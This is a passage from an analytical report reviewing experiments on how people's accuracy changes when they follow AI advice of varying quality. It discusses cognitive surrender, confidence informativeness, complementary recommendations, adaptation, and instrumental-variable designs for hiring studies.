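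In the first experiment, participants answered about 46% of questions correctly without AI. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that access to the chatbot raised this to 71% on questions where the chatbot was correct and lowered it to about 31% where it was wrong. People who opened the chat followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback.

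Each participant with a chatbot met both correct and wrong answers, so the experiment measures how well people tell them apart. It doesn't compare people who have a better AI with people who have a worse one. We can work out what such a comparison would show if people treated correct and wrong answers the same way however often each came up. With an AI that is right in a share c of cases:

accuracy = 0.71c + 0.31(1 − c) = 0.31 + 0.40c

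This gives 61% with a 75%-accurate AI and 65% with an 85%-accurate one. People would do worse with the AI than alone only if it were right less than about 38% of the time.

People already accept most of the AI's mistakes, so although they might scrutinise a better AI less, they could not do so by much. If the AI's accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, people would become more accurate unless their accuracy on its wrong answers fell from 31% to about 4%, assuming they did no better on its correct answers. They would probably also accept more of its correct answers, in which case even a fall to 4% would not cancel the gain.

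In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used an AI that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. Some had no AI, while others received answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model whose name they never saw. Most of those with the AI could choose whether to ask it, but in the last experiment its answers appeared automatically.

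In the three experiments that report accuracy, participants with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Participants who could ask the AI also rarely admitted they didn't know the answer. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for participants without AI. In a replication, the rates were 3% and 44%.

Accuracy alone understates this harm, because an "I don't know" lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. In the fourth of the five experiments, when no money was at stake, people working alone answered 28% of questions correctly, declined to answer 32% and got 40% wrong. With AI, they answered 11% correctly, declined 2% and got 87% wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

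These experiments also changed how much people relied on the AI while keeping its advice the same. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with AI, this raised accuracy from 10% to 17%, 11% to 16% and 7% to 14% in the three experiments. Where people could choose whether to ask the AI, the incentive also made them ask less often. In two of the three experiments, it made no clear difference to the accuracy of people without AI, so it probably helped mainly by making people reject bad advice. Incentives that made people equally sceptical of a good AI could lower their accuracy.

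### Why harm from bad advice is different

These results don't support the claim about recruiters, even though in both cases people followed an AI and did worse. The film experiments compared very bad advice with no advice, while the claim about recruiters is about good advice compared with somewhat worse advice.

If people accept almost any advice, their accuracy will rise and fall with its quality. Marcoccia and colleagues checked three stronger models and found that all three failed on the hardest film question but were often right on the others. If participants had accepted the stronger models' answers as readily as they accepted the weak model's, they would have been more accurate with the better AI.

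An experiment with only one level of advice quality also cannot show whether people become less selective as the advice improves. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

### A less accurate AI that helped more

One experiment did find that people with a more accurate AI ended up less accurate. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed 110 people a three-second animation of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They did this 100 times and learned the correct answer after each round.

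Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of five AIs. Four were right 66% of the time and the fifth 55%. The AIs also differed in how informative their confidence was, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly.

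| AI accuracy | Informativeness of its confidence | People's first answers | Final answers | Predicted final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People with the 55%-accurate AI did significantly better than those with three of the four more accurate ones, because they could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. If its confidence perfectly separated its correct answers from its wrong ones, people could accept the 55% that were correct and use their own judgment for the rest. They were right about 55% of the time alone, so they would reach 0.55 + (0.45 × 0.55), or about 80%. With a 66%-accurate AI whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is correct, the best they can do is accept every answer and be right 66% of the time,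 unless they know when their own judgment is reliable.

The last column comes from putting 55% into Li and Steyvers' formula for an ideal decision-maker who is always equally sure of her own answer. Let h be her accuracy alone, c the AI's accuracy, and d the gap between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations (measured on a log-odds scale). Then:

final accuracy = h[cΦ(r) + (1 − c)Φ(r + d)] + c[1 − Φ(r)]

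r = (logit(h) − logit(c)) / d − d/2

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x). The first term covers cases where the AI's confidence is too low and she keeps her own answer. The second covers cases where she accepts the AI's answer and it is right. When the confidence is useless, d is 0 and she accepts every AI suggestion.

The formula fits the results quite well without a term for lost effort. The less accurate AI helped more because people could be more selective with it. To isolate the effect of accuracy, we have to compare the two AIs whose confidence was equally informative. People reached 78% accuracy with both, whereas the formula predicts a gain of about 5 points for the more accurate AI. With only 21 to 23 people in each arm, the experiment cannot rule out a gain of that size or a small loss.

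The accuracy of people's first answers is a rough check on effort, because someone who expects good advice might watch the dots less carefully. Among the four 66%-accurate AIs, first answers were slightly less accurate when the AI's confidence was more informative, falling from 57% to 53%. People may have relaxed, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and there was no such fall among people with the 55%-accurate AI.

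Something similar could have happened to Dell'Acqua's recruiters if they saw a score as well as a recommendation. The 75% AI combined two algorithms, so a middling score might have shown them that the two disagreed. Recruiters could then have been more selective about when to follow the worse AI without trying any harder.

### More helpful advice and other advisers

An AI can also become better by giving more help, without becoming more accurate. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 132 people to put six objects in the right order using logical clues. In the middle part of the experiment, one group had no AI. The second group could accept a small penalty to have an AI reveal the correct position of one object, and the third could do the same for three objects. The AI was always right, but the researchers did not tell participants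 this.

The AI that revealed three positions raised the number of objects people placed correctly per minute, although the evidence is weak (p < 0.10). The AI that revealed only one did not help. When everyone then worked without AI, people who had used the three-position AI did about as well as those who had never had AI, and people who had used the one-position AI did somewhat worse (p = 0.08). In the model by Aouad and colleagues, a more capable AI can lower output because people try less hard. This experiment found no sign of that on average, either while people had AI help or afterward. But because the AI never made mistakes, the experiment could not test whether people stop noticing them.

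In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), the quality of the advice varied with its source. Students estimated how much of a news article a person had written and how much GPT-2, an older language model, had generated. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4, another student or a linguistic expert, and could revise their own. They moved further towards GPT-4's estimates than towards other students', and GPT-4's advice was also better, so they improved more with advice from GPT-4.

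Fu and Hanaki find that accuracy improved mainly when people relied on good advice, and that people relied more on sources they already trusted. These results involve both the quality of advice and whether people follow it, but do not cleanly separate the two. A student who moved towards GPT-4's estimate might have done so because of its name or because the number looked plausible. The effect of the name also seems to change over time, since students relied more on GPT-4 than on experts in the main experiment but less in a later one.

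People may also follow good and bad advice equally often but avoid some of the harm by following it only partly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose a treatment from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. How closely their choices matched the AI's did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, choosing a treatment next to the recommended one on the grid helped preserve decision quality. Recruiters who could only say yes or no could not follow advice partly.

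### People with AI and AI alone

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this field, combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It addresses a slightly different question from this report. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). These losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and they tended to occur when the AI alone was better than people alone.

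The recruiters with the 85% AI fit this pattern, since they were more accurate than recruiters without AI but much less accurate than the AI. The later dots experiment is an exception, because its participants averaged 73% with AI, higher than both the 55% they averaged alone and the 66% that most of the AIs achieved. They probably did better because many participants could see when the AI's confidence was low.

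People who are less accurate than their AI can still do better with it than they would with a worse one. In the lie-detection experiment, participants who did not know the AI's accuracy reached a final accuracy of 26% with the 20% AI, 38% with the 40% AI and 48% with the 60% AI. They went from 6 points above the AI to 2 points below it and then 12 points below it, so comparing them only with the AI would make them look worse as the advice improved.

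## Experiments that change reliance while the advice stays the same

To measure how following advice affects accuracy, researchers need to change people's willingness to follow it without changing the recommendations. The invented reminder did this, as did telling some participants in the lie-detection experiment how accurate their AI was. The recruiter experiment did not, because recruiters with the 85% AI both received different recommendations and followed more of them.

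### Making reliance visible to an evaluator

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. One later withdrew their data, leaving 449. After giving a first answer, a worker saw an AI's answer. The AI was right 85% of the time, and Almog told all the workers this. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep the first one or switch to the AI's, but could not pick a third.

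The job paid $10, and workers knew that the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay, guided by scores from an HR specialist. Almog randomised what the specialist would see. For 150 workers it was only their final accuracy. For the other 299 it was also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same job with the same AI again. (Half of the 299 also read that the firm had vouched for their track record. This made no clear difference, so Almog combines the two groups.)

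| | Reliance private | Change when visible | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | −4.3 points | 1.4 |
| Switched, when the first answer differed from the AI's | 64.0% | −8.0 points | 2.2 |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | +0.8 points | 1.2 |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | −2.7 points | 0.8 |
| Seconds on the first answer | 21.3 | +2.1 | 1.1 |
| Seconds on the choice to keep or switch | 10.1 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

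Almog measures reliance as the share of all images on which a worker switched. Visibility lowered it from 30.5% to 26.2%, and lowered final accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog does not divide one change by the other, but the ratio estimate is:

−0.027 / −0.043 ≈ +0.63

Taken literally, the estimate means that switching would have raised workers' chance of being right by about 63 percentage points on average in the cases where visibility stopped them from switching. The size is uncertain because the first stage, the estimated effect of visibility on switching, is only about three times its standard error. If the true effect were a 7-point drop in switching, the estimate would be about 40 points. The sign is more certain because the fall in accuracy is more than three standard errors from zero.

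### What else visibility could have changed

Once workers had seen the AI's answer, visibility could affect their accuracy only through whether they switched, because that was the only choice they had left. But they knew about the specialist before they gave their first answers, and may have worked harder on those. There is weak evidence that they spent about 2 seconds (10%) longer on each. Almog found no clear improvement in the accuracy of their first answers, but with a standard error of 1.2 points, a gain of up to about 3 points is possible.

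More accurate first answers would make switching look less useful than it was, because they would offset some of the damage from ignoring the AI. We can largely avoid this by measuring how much workers improved between their first and final answers. They gained 23.8 points when their reliance was private and 20.3 when it was visible. Dividing the 3.5-point difference by the 4.3-point fall in switching gives about 0.8. If we instead count every final answer that matched the AI's, including those that matched from the start, the published rates imply a fall from 82.8% to 79.4%, which again gives a ratio of about 0.8.

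Workers whose reliance was visible gave up switches that were about as useful as the ones they still made. Almog tested whether they had become more selective, giving up only the switches that would have hurt them, by taking the records of workers whose reliance was private and cancelling a random 14% of their switches. This lowered the average gain in those records from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the gain of the workers whose reliance was visible.

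Almog suggests that workers' judgment may even have got worse, because they were less accurate when they did not follow the AI. But cancelling some of their switches to the AI's answer at random would also lower accuracy in those cases, because workers would keep more first answers that were probably wrong.

The workers chose surprisingly poorly. In Almog's formal model, a worker who expects a penalty for relying on the AI gives up the least useful switches first. Almog later asked 93 returning workers to score other people's records, and paid them partly according to how accurate those people were. The scorers added about 1 point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each extra percentage point of reliance. A worker who expected that penalty should have given up only switches that raised the chance of being right by less than 0.36. The switches workers gave up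 would have raised it by about twice that much. The workers may have expected a harsher penalty or not known which switches mattered.

The same scores make monotonicity more plausible. The assumption would fail if some workers switched more when watched, which they might do if they thought using AI made them look modern. Almog allows that the effect could differ in direction between people. But 70 of the 93 scorers gave clear weight to reliance, and 69 of those 70 marked workers down for it, so probably few workers switched more to impress the specialist.

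### Why following helped here

Almog's positive ratio and Dell'Acqua's negative one are compatible. Dell'Acqua's estimate for recruiters was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from following the AI. The ratios also measure different things, since Almog's describes what happened when people ignored more of the same AI's answers, while Dell'Acqua's includes any effect that changing the AI had on accuracy.

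People also had much more to gain from an AI in the image task. Working alone, they were right 55% of the time, 30 percentage points below the AI. Recruiters without AI were right 72% of the time, 13 points below the better of the two imperfect AIs.

Even in the image task, the benefit depended on which answers people accepted. Workers whose reliance was private switched on 30.5 of every 100 images and gained 23.8 correct answers, or 0.78 per switch. They kept their own answers on about 17 other images where they disagreed with the AI. Switching on those too would have raised their accuracy from 79.1% to the AI's 85%, a gain of only 0.34 per switch. The workers were therefore fairly good at choosing when to switch.

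Almog's experiment is good evidence that following an 85%-accurate AI can make people more accurate, and that making them warier of it can do harm. It cannot show whether people check a better AI less carefully than a worse one, because it used only one AI.

### Randomising the recommendation itself

Researchers can also show different people different recommendations about the same applicant. The recommendation is then an instrument for the *decision*, so the researchers learn about the effect of hiring someone rather than the effect of following advice. McLaughlin and Spiess develop this approach in the November 2026 version of their paper.

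They start from three decisions that a manager might make about one applicant: what she would do if the AI recommended rejection, if it made no recommendation, and if it recommended hiring. They call these *potential decisions*. Only one of them ever happens. Each can be "hire" or "reject", so there are eight combinations, which fall into four types:

| Type of response | AI recommends rejecting | No recommendation | AI recommends hiring |
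|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Same decision | Same decision | Same decision |
| Comply | Reject | Either | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Either | Reject |
| Change | Opposite of her unprompted decision | Either | Opposite of her unprompted decision |

Their version of monotonicity is that a recommendation can move a manager towards what it recommends but never away from it, which rules out the last two types. This assumption is easier to believe than the monotonicity needed for the recruiter estimate, because it concerns opposite recommendations about one applicant and does not require the manager to follow one AI whenever she would follow another.

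The exclusion restriction now means that the firm's payoff depends on whether it hires the applicant, not on what the AI recommended. McLaughlin and Spiess note that this fails if the recommendation changes how someone carries out the decision, such as when they act or how much effort they put in.

Under these assumptions, the payoff from a set of recommendations has three parts:

payoff = payoff from the decisions people would make if the AI stayed silent + effect of hiring those whom a "hire" recommendation moves in − effect of hiring those whom a "reject" recommendation moves out

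A recommendation is therefore useful only when it changes a decision. If a manager would hire a candidate anyway, advice to hire that candidate achieves nothing, however accurate it is.

A manager's response to a recommendation can depend on how the AI makes its other recommendations. If an AI recommends hiring everyone, she learns nothing about an applicant from a "hire" recommendation. Researchers who combine results from several AIs therefore have to assume *invariance*, which means that people respond to a given recommendation the same way whichever AI it comes from. Dell'Acqua theorizes that invariance fails because people check a recommendation less when it comes from a better AI.

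### Worse advice that helped more

McLaughlin and Spiess tested their ideas by having 1,083 people make hiring decisions about 25 invented applicants. Each applicant had a role, which only the person could see, and one of five personality types, which only the AI could see. Participants could look at a chart showing how role and type together determined whether an applicant was good. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the salespeople and 40% of the communications staff. Someone who knew only the role, or only the type, could be right 76% of the time. Participants could win a $2 bonus for a correct decision but got no feedback along the way.

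Each person worked without AI or with one of four AIs. The *predictive* AI gave the recommendation most likely to be right for each personality type. The *complementary* AI left the engineers out of its calculations, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway, and gave the best recommendation for everyone else. The two *triage* AIs were versions of the first two that made no recommendation for some personality types.

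| | People's correct decisions | Standard error | Recommendations people overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.5% | 0.7 | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 0.5 | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 0.7 | 25.6% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 0.8 | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 1.1 | 28.2% |

The predictive AI's recommendations were right for 19 of the 25 applicants, or 76%. The make-up of the applicant pool implies that the complementary AI was right for 18, or 72%. Their recommendations differed for only one personality type, which had five applicants, three good and two bad. The predictive AI recommended hiring all five, and the complementary AI recommended rejecting them. Two of the good applicants were engineers, and people knew that engineers were always good, so they could ignore the complementary AI's mistakes about those two and still use its advice about the others.

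People with the complementary AI were therefore more selective. The formulas for yes-or-no decisions imply that they followed 89% of its correct recommendations and 37% of its wrong ones, compared with 87% and 59% for people with the predictive AI.

These results also show how badly the recruiter method can go wrong. Suppose we treated assignment to the predictive AI, instead of the complementary one, as an instrument for following advice. The predictive AI gave better advice, people followed it more often (80.3% against 74.4%), and they were less accurate. This is the pattern that Dell'Acqua reports for the 85% AI, but the gap in accuracy is 5.4 points with a standard error of about 0.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The ratio would be:

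(0.762 − 0.816) / (0.803 − 0.744) = −0.054 / 0.059 ≈ −0.9

This result arose because the complementary AI made its mistakes where people could catch them. Reading it as the effect of following the AI would imply that following almost always turned a correct decision into a wrong one. People need not have become careless to produce this result, and the same could be true of Dell'Acqua's recruiters if the 75% AI's mistakes were easier to catch.

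The advantage of complementary advice depended on people understanding how the AI worked. Of the 961 participants who had an AI, 585 correctly answered all the questions about this, and they did better with the other three AIs than with the predictive one. The remaining 376 participants did not do better with those three.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt invariance. For each personality type, McLaughlin and Spiess found the recommendation that had worked best in any group, and they combined these into a single rule. If people responded to a recommendation in the same way whichever AI made it, this rule should do at least as well as any of the four AIs. The rule is identical to the triage AI, and the group that used that AI was right 78.8% of the time, 2.8 percentage points less than the group with the complementary AI (standard error about 1.1). Chance may have affected which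 recommendations looked best, but people probably also interpreted the same recommendation differently depending on the AI. They had good reason to, because the complementary AI was always right when it recommended hiring a salesperson, whereas the predictive AI was sometimes wrong.

### How people adapt to an AI

People's responses can also change as they use an AI. Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that an ordinary comparison mixes together. Suppose we want to know how accurate recruiters are on their thirtieth CV, and have four randomly chosen groups:

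| Group | Accuracy on the thirtieth CV (invented) |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 72% |
| Get the AI for the first time on this CV | 78% |
| Have had the AI on every CV | 75% |
| Had the AI until now, but not on this CV | 70% |

The *immediate effect* compares the second group with the first and is +6 points. The *habituation effect* compares recruiters who are used to the AI with those seeing it for the first time and is −3 points. Together they make up the *global effect* of +3 points, which is what most trials try to measure. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the AI with those who never had it and is −2 points, which would suggest that using the AI had reduced their own skill.

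If recruiters gradually stop checking an AI because it keeps being right, the habituation effect should be negative, and more negative for the 85% AI than for the 75% AI. If they relax as soon as they read how good it is, the harm will appear in the immediate effect instead. Dell'Acqua's experiment cannot distinguish the two, because every recruiter with an AI had it from the practice rounds onwards. A negative habituation effect might also mean that people tired of an AI and started ignoring its good advice, rather than over-relying on it, so researchers need to check whether people came to follow the advice more or less often.

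Few trials look for any of this, although people in the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed typically made 28 decisions each. The review found that 51 of 274 trials dealt with adaptation. It was a quick review in which an AI tool found and sorted the papers and one person checked the results. She changed the tool's answer about adaptation for 36 trials, so the count could be wrong, but only a large error would change the conclusion that few trials study adaptation.

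Adaptation also affects how researchers should randomise. In 52 of the trials, they randomised access to the AI separately for each decision. Suppose people become more willing to follow an AI the more they see it, until those who always have it follow it 20 percentage points more often than they did at first. In a trial that shows the AI for a random half of decisions, this increase would be only about 10 points. If the AI is right 85% of the time and people are equally likely to follow correct and wrong recommendations, each 1-point increase in how often they follow it adds 0.7 points of accuracy. The trial would then understate the effect of permanent access by about 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.

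Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to avoid this. Some people always have the AI, some never have it, and the rest either gain or lose it at a randomly chosen point. This allows unbiased estimates of all four effects but needs many more people. In their simulations of growing deference to an AI, with half the adaptation in the example above, the design needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision did.

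They also define effects for the decisions that change because of the AI. A decision is *yielding* if the person would have gone against the recommendation without seeing it but follows it when she does, and *contrarian* if the reverse is true. To estimate the effect on yielding decisions, researchers need to run the AI in the background when people are working without it, so that they can see how often those people agree with it anyway. (Dell'Acqua counted this agreement as zero.) If there are no contrarian decisions:

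effect on yielding decisions = (accuracy with the AI − accuracy without it) / (agreement with the AI − agreement without it)

This ratio has two versions, one for people seeing the AI for the first time and one for people who are used to it. Wang and Baiocchi calculate both in three simple models of adaptation. In the first, people come to follow the AI more, and in the second, they grow tired of its mistakes and follow it less. In these two models, both ratios equal 2 × advice quality − 1, which is 0.5 for the 75% AI and 0.7 for the 85% AI. In the third, people learn which recommendations to trust, so the ratio is higher for those who are used to the AI.

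These numbers are probably too high for recruiters. The models assume that people working alone agree with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, so they have no knowledge of their own to lose by yielding. A recruiter who is right 72.3% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, disagrees with it more often when it is wrong. If she yielded in a random selection of disagreements, the ratio would be about 0.07 for the 75% AI and 0.37 for the 85% AI. The first two models also leave out any loss of selectivity, so they cannot represent the problem that worries Dell'Acqua. In the first model, becoming more deferential to a good AI always raises accuracy.

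### Crossing the quality of advice with a push to follow it

A single experiment could measure both the effect of a better AI and the effect of following it. Suppose we randomly give recruiters either the 75% AI or the 85% AI. Half of each group also gets a push to follow it, in the form of a message that the client would like them to depart from the AI only when they have a clear reason. The message is the same for both AIs and contains nothing about how accurate they are or what kinds of mistakes they make. The results might look like this:

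| | No push | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 75% AI: recommendations followed | 60% | 70% |
| 75% AI: correct decisions | 75% | 77% |
| 85% AI: recommendations followed | 74% | 84% |
| 85% AI: correct decisions | 74% | 78% |

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Result | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% AI against 75% AI, no push | −1 point | The effect of upgrading the AI in normal use | Whether following more caused the fall |
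| 85% AI against 75% AI, with the push | +1 point | The effect of the same upgrade when the client encourages following | Whether following more caused the rise |
| Push against no push, 75% AI | +2 points, ratio 0.2 | The effect of following this AI in the decisions that the push switched | The effect in all other decisions |
| Push against no push, 85% AI | +4 points, ratio 0.4 | The effect of following this AI in the decisions that the push switched | The effect in all other decisions |
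| Effect of the push with the 85% AI minus its effect with the 75% AI | +2 points | Whether encouraging people to follow helps more with the better AI | Whether this is because of the advice or because the push switched different kinds of decisions |

In this example, following the advice more often raises accuracy with either AI, but upgrading the AI without a push lowers accuracy. The recruiter method would divide the 1-point fall in accuracy by the 14-point difference in following, which gives −0.07. With the push, the same calculation for the same two AIs would give +0.07, and neither number is the effect of following the advice.

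Using the ratios to explain the upgrade's effect requires assuming that the decisions people switch because a client asks them to are like those they switch because their AI is better. The 85% AI raised following by 14 points, and in the decisions that the push switched, each extra point of following raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Under that assumption, the extra following added 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 points to accuracy, and something else took away 6.6. But the two kinds of decision may be quite different.

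Like the invented reminder, the push satisfies the exclusion restriction for yes-or-no decisions with a fixed AI, but it could still violate monotonicity. Researchers could check whether the push made recruiters follow the advice less often on any kind of CV or within any group of recruiters. A decrease would show that monotonicity had failed, but finding none would not prove that it held.

A fifth group without AI would show how often recruiters agree with each AI without seeing its advice. To learn about habituation, researchers could give some recruiters their AI only halfway through the experiment. As with the reminder, they should randomise recruiters, not individual CVs.

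### Why the AIs need to make many different mistakes

With the 85% AI in the example, the push switches 10 decisions in every 100, 7 to correct advice and 3 to wrong advice. If all recruiters read the same 32 CVs, those 3 harmful switches all come from the AI's mistakes on about 5 CVs. If the push led 60% of recruiters to accept one of those mistakes, that mistake would account for almost 2 of the 3 harmful switches. As with the recruiters' selectivity, one unusual CV could therefore change the result, however many recruiters took part.

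A better design would draw each recruiter's 32 CVs at random from a pool of, say, 400. The 85% AI would make 60 mistakes in the pool and the 75% AI would make 100. When the AIs made only 5 and 8 mistakes, luck in the choice of CVs could easily produce a 15-point difference in how often recruiters caught them. With 60 and 100 mistakes, the difference due to luck would fall to between 4 and 5 points if the CVs vary as much in difficulty as Dell'Acqua's seem to.

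A large pool would also contain mistakes that both AIs make. With 30 of these, researchers could compare how recruiters with different AIs respond to the same wrong advice about the same applicants. If recruiters with the 85% AI caught fewer of them, the reason could not be that their AI's mistakes were harder to spot. This would be the most direct test of whether a better AI makes people less careful, and the evidence would be stronger if those recruiters also spent less time on the CVs.

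Even then, the experiment would compare only two particular AIs. The 72%-accurate AI helped people more than the 76%-accurate one because of where it made its mistakes. To draw general conclusions about accuracy, researchers would need several AIs at each level, with mistakes in different places.

They would also need far more recruiters than Dell'Acqua had. With about 40 recruiters per group, his standard error for a difference in accuracy was about 1.6 points. An experiment with the same number of decisions per recruiter would need about 200 recruiters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect of the push with one AI. It would need about 400 per group to detect a 2-point difference between the effects of the push with the two AIs, and about 800 to detect a 1-point fall in accuracy from the upgrade.
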